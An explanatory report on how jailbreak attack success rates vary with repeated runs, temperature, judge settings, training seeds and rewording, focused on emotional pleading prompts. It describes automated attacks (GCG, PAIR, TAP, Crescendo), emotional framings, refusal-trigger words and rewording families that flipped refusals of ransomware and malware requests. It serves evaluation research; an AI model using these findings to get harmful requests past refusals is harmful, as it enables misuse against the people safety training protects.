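# Run-to-run variance and paraphrase sensitivity in attack success rates under emotional framing

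## What an attack success rate estimates and what makes it move

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a language model helps with. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with harmful acts such as fraud, violence and break-ins. To test this training, evaluators send a model a list of such requests, often with a trick to get past the refusal, and count the responses that help. They consider a model with a low rate robust.

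Emotional framing is one of these tricks. The attacker surrounds the request with emotional text (distress, pleading, guilt, urgency, affection) and leaves the task unchanged. The framing effect is the ASR with the framing minus the ASR for the same requests asked neutrally.

An ASR also changes when the model and the emotion stay the same. Some responses change when the same test is repeated, and rewording the plea, switching graders or drawing another hundred requests also shifts the percentage. Any of these can produce a gap of a few points between two models, or between a neutral and a pleading prompt.

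### From a request to a percentage

One framing can have many wordings, each a different text that expresses it. For example, a request for help getting into another person's email account is one plain sentence in its neutral form. To make a pleading version, an evaluator keeps that sentence unchanged and adds a few lines before it, in which a frightened user begs for help because a relative has gone missing. Another evaluator might write about a stalker instead, or use half as many words.

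*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) put a first-person statement of distress in front of 512 otherwise unchanged requests, some harmful and some benign. The statements came from six families of expression with eight templates each, which makes 48 wordings of a single framing. Human annotators and a language model checked a sample to make sure that the added lines had not changed the aim or risk of the request. With distress added, the ASR stayed at zero on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and rose from zero to 0.52% on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. That rise can be no more than a few responses, since the test half held 256 requests in all. Refusals of benign requests rose much more, from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen3-8B. So it is not safe to assume that emotion raises the ASR.

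Emotional and neutral wordings can also differ in more than emotion. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) studied AI agents that received requests in Korean. Its original urgency template contained procedural instructions, which may have raised the number of violations on their own. With those instructions neutralised, urgent requests still led to more violations than matched neutral ones on all three Qwen3 models, but the paired comparisons left substantial uncertainty.

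Before the text reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template (markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) and often adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) at the top. The model then produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. Temperature controls how random that draw is. At 1, the draw uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values increasingly favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. A run is one sampled response to one exact prompt under fixed settings.

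Runs can differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that 5–12% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, changed verdict at least once over five seeds.

The verdict comes from a judge, which can be a person, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model with written instructions. Larsen's judge sorted responses into refusal, partial help and full compliance, and for Llama 3.1 8B the shares were 83.1%, 10.9% and 5.9%. The ASR is 5.9% if only full compliance counts as a success, and 16.8% if partial help counts too. The evaluator scores each success as 1 and everything else as 0, and the average is the ASR.

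### The quantity behind the percentage

Because of the random draw, the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Its success probability, p(i, w, m), is the chance that the judge scores one run of request i in wording w on model m as compliance. If p is 0.2, about one run in five succeeds, but an evaluator who runs the prompt once sees only a 0 or a 1.

The ASR of model m under a framing estimates the average of p(i, w, m) over some population of requests and wordings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attack success probability" for the quantity that an ASR estimates. Evaluators choose the population and do not always state their choice. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in the test) from generalized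 accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The same distinction applies to wordings. An evaluator who tests one pleading paragraph has measured that paragraph. A statement about pleading in general needs an average over many pleading texts, and the framing effect is then the average of

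p(i, emotional wording, m) − p(i, neutral wording, m)

over requests and over emotional wordings.

Rates also differ in how they count repeated attempts. The one-shot rate is the ASR when each request gets a single run, or the mean over runs when it gets several. The any-of-k rate is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the all-of-k rate is the share for which all k succeed.

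### A coin with an unknown bias

A fair coin tossed 100 times will usually not land heads exactly 50 times. Over many series of 100 tosses, the number of heads averages 50, and its typical distance from 50 is 5. The typical distance between an estimate and the true value is called the standard error, here 5 percentage points. A 95% interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method that contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For the coin, it extends about two standard errors each way, so someone who sees 46 heads and knows nothing else about the coin would put its chance of heads between roughly 36% and 56%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tosses.

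If a coin lands heads 4% of the time, a hundred tosses give 4 heads on average, but about one series in ten gives 7 or more. A thousand tosses practically never give 70 or more heads.

Even at temperature 0, a model's score depends on which questions were drawn for the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Suppose that each model always gives the same answer to the same question. If the evaluator drew another 100 questions from the same larger stock, the number A got right would still vary, with a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is little evidence that B is better.

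### The layers of variation

An ASR has at least five sources of chance, compared with one for the coin. A claim about a training method adds a sixth.

| Layer | What could have been different | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Another set of harmful tasks | More requests |
| Wordings | Another text for the same framing | More wordings |
| Format and settings | Chat template, system prompt, temperature, numerical precision | More configurations |
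| Runs | Another random draw for the same prompt | More runs |
| Judge verdicts | Another judge, or a second verdict from the same one | More judges; repeated verdicts help only with a judge's inconsistency |
| Training run | Another model from the same recipe and a new seed | More trained models |

Extra runs are the cheapest thing to add, because nobody has to write anything new, and their effect has a ceiling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic. With N requests and K runs of each, the squared standard error is

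(variance of p between requests + average variance between runs of one request ÷ K) ÷ N.

Only the second term inside the bracket shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Compared with one run per request, two runs cut the squared standard error by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs cannot cut it by more than two thirds.

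In safety tests, repeating runs on the same requests may remove anywhere from none to all of the error in the estimated ASR. Two models could both have an ASR of 4% for different reasons. If every request to the first model has a success probability of 0.04, enough runs would determine the rate exactly. If 4% of requests to the second always succeed and the rest never do, a thousand runs add nothing to the first run. An evaluator who makes one run per request gets about four successes in a hundred from either model and cannot distinguish the two cases. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which concerns benchmarks scored by a language model, makes the general point that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

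Lowering the temperature does not help either, and Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In a simple case where the response is a single token, temperature 0 turns every p above one half into 1 and every p below one half into 0. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between requests, which reruns cannot reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

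Adding more requests therefore helps most directly, but safety tests have too few of them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that harmful-request datasets usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, and they cite evaluations that used as few as 40.

The same applies to wordings and formats. Twenty runs of one pleading paragraph estimate the ASR for that paragraph more precisely but give no information about other wordings. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to append to the request, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with small differences in implementation. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable set-ups with a system prompt and fell to 47% without one. This shows that details many readers would consider minor can change a rate substantially. The size of the spread does not carry over to pleading prompts, because GCG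 does not use emotion and these rates count a request as a success if any of many attempts at it succeeded.

A judge's random errors on borderline responses partly cancel over many verdicts, but a consistent bias does not. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. If a judge is more lenient towards one model's style of response, adding requests only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. *Ask Which, Not How Good* derives the same result for any benchmark with an automated judge, showing that this bias can be reduced only by adding judges, not test items.

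*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much judges can contribute to the variance in ratings. Three judge models rated 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements over particular items made up another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its own. Because the set of responses was fixed, this small share is not evidence about how much rewording a plea changes the response of the model under attack.

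Messing also shows that an interval that leaves out a layer can miss the true value more often as data is added. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, a nominal 95% interval based on one judge and one set of instructions worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra comparisons had narrowed the interval around the average for that single configuration, which differed from the true value.

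### When the claim is about training

The first five layers are enough for a claim about one finished model. A claim like "This safety method makes models resist pleading" covers every model the method could have produced, so it also has to account for randomness in training, such as the order of the data.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

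*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. The study used 25 recipes of pretraining data and pretrained three models on each. Two copies of each pretrained model then received the same safety training with different random seeds, for 150 models in all. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in attack success rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Those shares have wide intervals (12% to 70% for the recipe), and the models had only a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. The finding on which prompts break a model is much firmer. Per-prompt success rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models from different pretraining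 runs on the same data. An emotional wording that works on one model may therefore succeed partly because of chance differences in that model's training.

Some researchers now train each method several times. *DACE* (2026), for example, trains two safety methods with three seeds each and treats a gap between them as noise when it is no larger than the spread across seeds.

### Four per cent against seven

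Suppose a results table lists attack success rates of 4% for model A and 7% for model B under pleading prompts. If each model answered 100 requests once, the difference is three responses. Before calling B less robust, a reader would need to know how many responses each rate is based on, how many different pleading paragraphs the evaluators used, whether the judge is harsher on B's style of answer than on A's, and what B's rate is on neutral requests. If B's neutral rate is also 7%, the pleading has had no effect on its measured rate.

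## Repeating the same prompt: temperature, seeds and judge noise

An evaluator who sends one pleading prompt to the same model five times may get four refusals and one helpful answer. Random token sampling is the obvious cause, but the servers that run the model and the judge that scores its responses also vary between runs.

### How temperature changes the odds

At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. Software then converts the scores into probabilities:

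probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. If one token is r times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software handles that case separately.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 90% chance of starting its response to a harmful request with "Sorry" and a 10% chance of starting with "Sure", odds of 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and "Sure" appears about 1.2% of the time. At temperature 2 the odds fall to 3 to 1, and "Sure" appears 25% of the time. At temperature 0 "Sure" never appears.

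The opening of a response matters because each token depends on all the tokens before it, including the model's own. Instructions are likely to follow "Sure, here is how", while more refusal is likely to follow "Sorry, I can't". One unlikely draw at the start can therefore determine how a response of several hundred words is judged, although some responses open with a warning and then help anyway.

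Temperature thus changes the success probability itself. As in Miller's single-token case, lowering the temperature moves probabilities below 0.5 towards 0 and those above 0.5 towards 1. A test set usually contains requests of both kinds, so its ASR can rise, fall or barely change.

Temperature can also change the measured framing effect. If a plea raises the chance of "Sure" from 5% to 40%, the effect is 35 points at temperature 1 but zero at temperature 0, because "Sorry" is still the more likely token. If a plea raises it from 45% to 55%, the effect is 10 points at temperature 1 but 100 points at temperature 0, because "Sure" becomes the more likely token. Real responses rarely depend on a single token, so the distortion should be milder in practice.

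### Why temperature 0 still varies

Temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, does not make commercial models repeatable. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate between runs was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, explains how this happens. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme case, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

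Horace He shows that a model's output for the same prompt can vary because the server's batch size changes. A server groups many users' requests into a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Since batch size depends on traffic, other people's requests can alter the last digits of a token's score and change which of two almost tied top tokens is chosen. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but He's analysis shows that this is not the main cause. The calculations in a normal pass through a language model run in a fixed order and give the same result whenever the server processes exactly the same set of requests.

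He asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After He replaced the calculations with versions that keep the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate timing test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the method was soon built into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Evaluators who run an open-weight model themselves can therefore get exactly repeatable results, while those who use a company's hosted model depend on what the company offers.

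Hosted models have other sources of variation. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) names mixture-of-experts routing as one. In models with this design, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can differ between runs. Hosting companies may also run the same model on different hardware or at different numerical precision, so outputs can vary when a service spreads requests over several hosts.

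Repeats made close together can miss such changes. In early tests for *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which studies how models answer questions that their reference material only partly covers, one case at temperature 0 looked stable at first, with nine of ten same-day runs in agreement. When the researchers repeated it three times after a gap of six days, every run reversed the earlier answer. The researchers wrote that "Temperature 0 gave agreement, not stability", and they switched to repeated sampling at the default temperature.

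### How often refusals flip

Larsen (revised October 2026) measured how much temperature and seed affect refusals. The study tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385), without any added attack text. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds, for 70,080 responses in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the responses, again with three possible verdicts.

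The flip rate is the share of prompts whose verdict changes at least once over repeated runs. Larsen's results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Temperature 0 (5 runs) | 0.3 (5 runs) | 0.7 (5 runs) | 1.0 (5 runs) | All temperatures (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
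| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Every model had the fewest flips at temperature 0, but still had some. The last column is higher than the others partly because more runs give a verdict more chances to change. A prompt with a 5% success probability has a 23% chance of flipping within 5 runs and a 64% chance within 20. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

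Using three verdict classes also inflates the figure. The average over the four models in the last column is 24.9%. It falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal. ASR counts each response as either a success or a failure, so the two lower figures are the relevant ones here.

Most of the instability came from borderline requests. Larsen scored each prompt by the share of its 20 responses that received its most common verdict. The 112 requests involving copyright averaged 0.57 and got full compliance 45.9% of the time. The 15 self-harm requests averaged 0.99. These categories are rough because Larsen assigned them afterwards by keyword. Within each model, prompts with more compliance were less stable, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This would be expected when most prompts have compliance rates near zero, because an increase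 from zero brings the rate closer to an even chance.

Successes were often easy to repeat, however. In 454 combinations of a prompt and a model, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. For half of these combinations, Larsen estimated that an attacker would need an average of two tries or fewer.

In an analysis that Larsen presents as exploratory, prompts with several sentences were slightly less stable than short ones (a correlation of −0.21). Larsen compared different requests, not the same request with and without extra text, so the result doesn't show whether the sentences added by emotional framing make a request less stable.

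Larsen also checked how often a single run of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict as the majority of runs of that prompt. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With all temperatures pooled, it was 92.5%. Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The agreement figures are slightly inflated because the majority includes the run being tested.

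The majority verdict is also the wrong quantity to estimate for an ASR. A majority vote counts a request that succeeds in two runs out of five as 0, even though its chance of success is probably near 0.4. If many requests are like this, voting hides a large part of the risk that averaging the five runs would show.

All four models are small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones flip as often.

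### The judge's share of the noise

Some of Larsen's flips came from the Claude judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text with all five seeds for 154 prompts (17.6%), but the judge gave mixed verdicts on 9 of them. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. Llama gave identical text for 643 prompts (73.4%), and the judge gave mixed verdicts on only 1 of them. Most of Qwen's changes in wording did not change the verdict.

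Switching to a different judge affected the scores more than rerunning the same one. Two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, scored the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, and agreed on 89.1% of them. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 5.6% of the responses as full compliance, and Claude labeled 8.3%.

Evaluation software can introduce judge noise without its users noticing. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature for its judge, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. On items near the pass mark, verdicts disagreed in up to about half of 20 identical runs. Tamba then made 690 calls to judges from two providers under various settings. Even when the settings allowed only the most likely token, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed.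 Tamba chose borderline items on purpose, so verdicts on typical items should change less often.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same partial improvement on 29 questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and from 13.9% to 7.9% when GPT-4.1-mini was. One question still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0.

Averages are much more stable than individual verdicts as the judge's temperature rises. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the correlation between the average score and the level of flattery the researchers had built into the response stayed at about 0.88. In the physics study mentioned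 above, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked exam answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. With no solution to consult, its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 as a fraction of the marks. Neither study involved refusals. A wider spread of scores could also change the ASR if success depends on a strict pass mark, for example when most responses fall just below it.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) asked models which of two responses was safer and found that some judges changed their votes at temperature 0. A tiny numerical difference can only reverse a vote when the model's scores for the two options are nearly equal, so a flip may mean that the responses are about equally safe rather than that the judge is faulty. On this view, a judge's 5 to 5 split on a response is useful information that a single verdict would lose.

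Conversely, a judge can give the same arbitrary verdict on every run. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes a test for this. The evaluator keeps greedy decoding but adds 64 random characters to the judge's instructions, with a note to ignore them, and changes the characters on each run. This produces about as much variation as a temperature of 0.5. A verdict that changes under this test is unreliable, even if the judge always repeats it with the unmodified prompt.

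### Target temperature against judge temperature

Monteuuis and colleagues compared the two temperatures directly. They ran four automated attacks, each with five seeds, on five open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a subset of the JailbreakBench collection of harmful requests. Best-of-N randomly alters a request until one version succeeds. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request, and Crescendo works up to it over several turns of conversation. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's model for labeling content as safe or unsafe.

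Moving the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the ASR by at most 18 points. The ASR did not consistently rise or fall with temperature, and different attacks peaked at different temperatures. This fits the "Sorry" and "Sure" calculation, in which a lower temperature pushes some requests towards refusal and others towards compliance.

The judge had a larger effect. Monteuuis and colleagues asked it for up to ten verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if all of them were "harmful". Going from one verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge at temperature 0, ten verdicts gave exactly the same ASR as one. The repeats therefore measured the judge's inconsistency on a stored response, since new responses from the target model would sometimes have differed.

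Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The paper describes the largest of these changes in two incompatible ways. According to its introduction, a higher judge temperature "inflates single-shot ASR by up to 54 percentage points". In its results, the 54 points are a fall, from 86% to 32%, for Crescendo under the ten-verdict rule. The results are more believable, since they give both rates and since an inconsistent judge makes ten identical verdicts harder to get. (The abstract has a similar problem: it puts the drop from repeated judging at up to 30 points, where the results give 12 to 24.)

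Moderate judge noise can explain even the fall to 32%, because all ten verdicts must agree that a response is harmful. Suppose the judge labels each of the successful 86% harmful nine times out of ten. The chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which lowers the ASR to 30%. With a single verdict per response, the same judge would have given an ASR of 77%.

The judge also matters during an attack's search for a working prompt. When the search accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, rather than one, the later ASR under the ten-verdict rule was 12 to 30 points higher. For Best-of-N with the larger judge, the judge's temperature during the search made a further difference of up to 30 points.

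The results on seeds are weak. Rates from different seeds were within 20 points of each other for most combinations, but 50 points apart in the worst case. The researchers attribute part of this spread to an evaluation set of ten prompts, where each prompt changes the rate by 10 points. But their appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. If there were only ten prompts, those intervals are about ten times too narrow. Each seed also restarted the whole attack, so the spread includes differences between attack prompts as well as between responses to the same prompt.

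Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers need not report the target's temperature, because it never changed the ranking of the attacks. That may be reasonable for attacks that succeed most of the time and differ widely, but it is bad advice for emotional framing. In *EmoRSS*, the effect of added distress on Qwen3-8B was about half a point, and a shift of 18 points would hide it.

### Agents at temperature 0

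In Larsen's short exchanges, temperature 0 removed more than half of the flips in most models, but it did not help in a much larger test of AI agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave 500 programming tasks to three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools). They ran every combination ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at 0, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

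The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation between runs for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and for four it was larger. For Qwen3-32B with one scaffold, it rose from 1.4 to 1.8 points. A standard deviation based on ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why none of the six decreased.

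The likely reason is length. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. If one agent opens a different file, it reads different text, which affects everything it does next. A small numerical difference can grow over many thousands of tokens, whereas a chat model's refusal may be only two sentences long. An emotional plea to an agent that can send emails or edit files is probably closer to the programming case, but nobody has measured this.

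Temperature changed the average for one model, DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same scaffold. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise.

### When the setting is missing

Evaluators can no longer count on choosing the temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5, like Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of 0.

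In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models graded the same 23 students' programming homework five times. The GPT-5 models in the study accept no temperature below 1, while GPT-4.1 accepts 0. The confidence labels attached to the grades never changed between runs for GPT-4.1, but 7.9% changed for GPT-5 and 9.7% for GPT-5-mini. The models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

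If a judge model doesn't let evaluators set the temperature, they can choose another that still accepts temperature 0, or average several verdicts on each response. The missing setting matters less for the target model, since most people use it at the default temperature anyway. But if an evaluator compares model A at temperature 0 with model B, which runs only at its default, the difference between their attack success rates reflects the settings as well as the models.

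### Single verdicts and the mean

Random variation between runs can make a single verdict nearly uninformative while barely changing the ASR. If a quarter of the requests in a test have a success probability of one half and the rest always give the same result, the outcome of a single run for each request in that quarter is a coin toss, but these random differences largely cancel out across requests. With 876 requests, as in Larsen's study, the ASR would typically vary by about 0.8 points from run to run. With 100 requests it would vary by 2.5 points, and averaging five runs of each request would reduce that to 1.1 points.

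Temperature can shift the mean attack success rate as well as its spread. Repeated runs at temperature 0, however many, won't show what DeepSWE-preview does at temperature 1. The same applies to a judge's settings.

The distinction matters most when an evaluator goes beyond the ASR and lists the requests that pleading "unlocked". Suppose that pleading has no effect in the test with 100 requests, and the evaluator runs each request once neutrally and once with the plea. Of the 25 coin-toss requests, about six will fail with the neutral prompt and succeed with the plea, and about six others will do the reverse. An evaluator who reports only the first group would be mistaking noise for successful manipulation. Running each version several times would show that these requests succeed about half the time either way.

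None of the repeated-run studies described here used emotional prompts, so it is unknown whether distress or pleading makes a model's verdicts less stable, or whether a framing effect measured at temperature 0 would be the same at temperature 1. Running Larsen's design on a neutral and a pleading version of each request could answer both questions. Until then, evaluators comparing the two versions should use the same temperature and judge settings for both and run them in the same period, so that a change in the hosted model is not mistaken for an effect of the plea.

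## Small changes of wording

Rewording a request can by itself change the verdict. Repeated runs keep the prompt the same, but two users who want the same thing will word it differently, and so will two evaluators.

### How one word can tip a refusal

The effect of a rewording depends on how likely the model was to comply with the original request. If a rewording triples the odds of compliance, a success probability of 50% rises to 75%, 10% rises to 25%, and 1% rises to only about 3%. A small change of wording therefore changes many verdicts near the refusal boundary, where the model is about as likely to refuse as to help, and very few far from it.

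In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They added one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of each of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

To trace the cause, the researchers appended 24 harm words to 96 prompts and compared each word with a neutral partner ("bomb" with "garden", "illegal" with "compass"). They recorded the model's internal activity just before its response began. Most of the harm words shifted that activity in nearly the same direction. Adding this shift to the model's activity without changing the prompt raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting it undid 41% to 92% of the rise caused by an inserted word.

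They then used the shift to rank 71,583 words on one of the models. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved it furthest towards refusal. Words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", moved it furthest away from refusal. Words like "educational", "professional" and "fictional" did not lower refusals, although the researchers had guessed they would.

The ranking also worked on words that were part of the request. In benign prompts that models tend to refuse, replacing the most refusal-prone word with a harmless synonym cut refusals by 5 to 29 points, while replacing an inert word cut them by 1 to 5. In harmful prompts, a similar replacement cut refusals by 8 to 23 points, but only 64% of those prompts allowed one, mainly because words like "self-harm" often have no harmless synonym. A safety classifier's harmfulness score for the responses rose by at most 0.04,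 so a fall in refusals does not imply an equal rise in attack success rate. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms kept the meaning.

A frightened plea may mention a stalker, an overdose or a suicide, and these words push a model towards refusal while the emotion may push it towards helping. This could be one reason why distress raised refusals of benign requests in *EmoRSS*, though nobody has tested this. The rankings also differ between models, so the same plea can contain a strong cue for one model and a weak one for another.

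### Rewording, tone and new facts

Evaluators often use "rephrasing" to describe very different edits. For example, the request "Tell me how to get into someone else's email account" could be paraphrased as "How can I access an email account that belongs to another person?" Adding "Please, I'm begging you" changes the tone but adds no information. Adding a story about a missing sister whose last messages may be in the account gives the model new facts and a reason to help. That reason might raise compliance even if the user told the story without any feeling.

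*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), an early large test of wording, shows that the effect of rewording depends heavily on the type of edit. It rewrites each of 440 unsafe instructions in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, translations, ciphers and persuasion. Turning the instructions into questions lowered compliance by up to 13 points in six of eight models and raised it by 2 points in the other two. Using technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight, perhaps because they replace everyday words that trigger refusals. Each model gave one response per request at a temperature of 0.7, so changes of a point or two could be noise.

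Adding arguments to a request affected some models much more than rewording it did. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the original requests. Phrasing them as questions added 2 percentage points, misspellings added 5 and technical terms added 19, while the five persuasion techniques added between 52 and 65. None of the five was an emotional appeal, but when a plea includes a justification, much of its effect may come from the justification.

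A short emotional prefix can convey an instruction as well as an emotion. Native Korean speakers rated the original urgency wording in *Same Intent, Different Actions* 5.0 out of 5 for urgency and 4.6 for suggesting that the model should skip procedural checks.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) grades edits by how much of the original content they keep. The first level changes only the wording and keeps every entity, event and action. The second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. Emotional prompts usually add material, so evaluators need to reverse the scale and count the people, events and reasons that the plea introduces.

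### How often rewording changes the verdict

In January 2026, Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, examined prompts that two OpenAI models had already refused. The study used 66 prompts for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o, all requests for harmful material such as ransomware notes, keyloggers (programs that record keystrokes) and other malware. Heverin made 25 variants of each from five families of edits:

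- giving the model a role, such as researcher
- changing the scope or level of detail
- adding limits, such as asking for a non-operational description
- making the request hypothetical
- asking for concepts instead of procedures

Heverin read all 3,274 responses and counted partial or full compliance as a flip. GPT-4.1 flipped on 5.3% of the variants and GPT-4o on 4.4%. The flips were concentrated in a minority of prompts. GPT-4.1 flipped on at least one variant for 31.8% of its prompts, and GPT-4o for 27.7%. If every GPT-4.1 prompt had the same 5.3% flip rate, the model would have flipped at least once in 25 tries on about three quarters of them.

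The type of output requested predicted flips much better than the style of edit. On GPT-4.1, requests for ransomware text flipped in 24.0% of runs, requests for keylogger code in 9.3% and requests for malware code in none. The figures for GPT-4o were 16.0%, 6.7% and zero. The style of edit had only a weak association with the outcome (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.09 for both models). The odds calculation would predict this pattern if the models were closer to writing ransomware text than malware code, because edits that shift the odds by similar amounts would then flip requests for the text often and requests for the code never.

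The evidence for individual categories is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The percentages for ransomware text are consistent with as few as three prompts with 25 variants each (18 and 12 flips out of 75), and a keyword rule assigned the categories. Heverin also did not rerun the unmodified prompts as a control, so some flips may be run-to-run noise. A request for a non-operational description is also a milder task than the original, so wording alone did not cause every flip.

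*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) deals with both problems. The researchers gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Chat models tend to refuse or distort harmful text when asked to rewrite it, so the researchers made the paraphrases by machine-translating each request into another language and back. The table gives the percentage of requests that received unsafe help at temperature 0.

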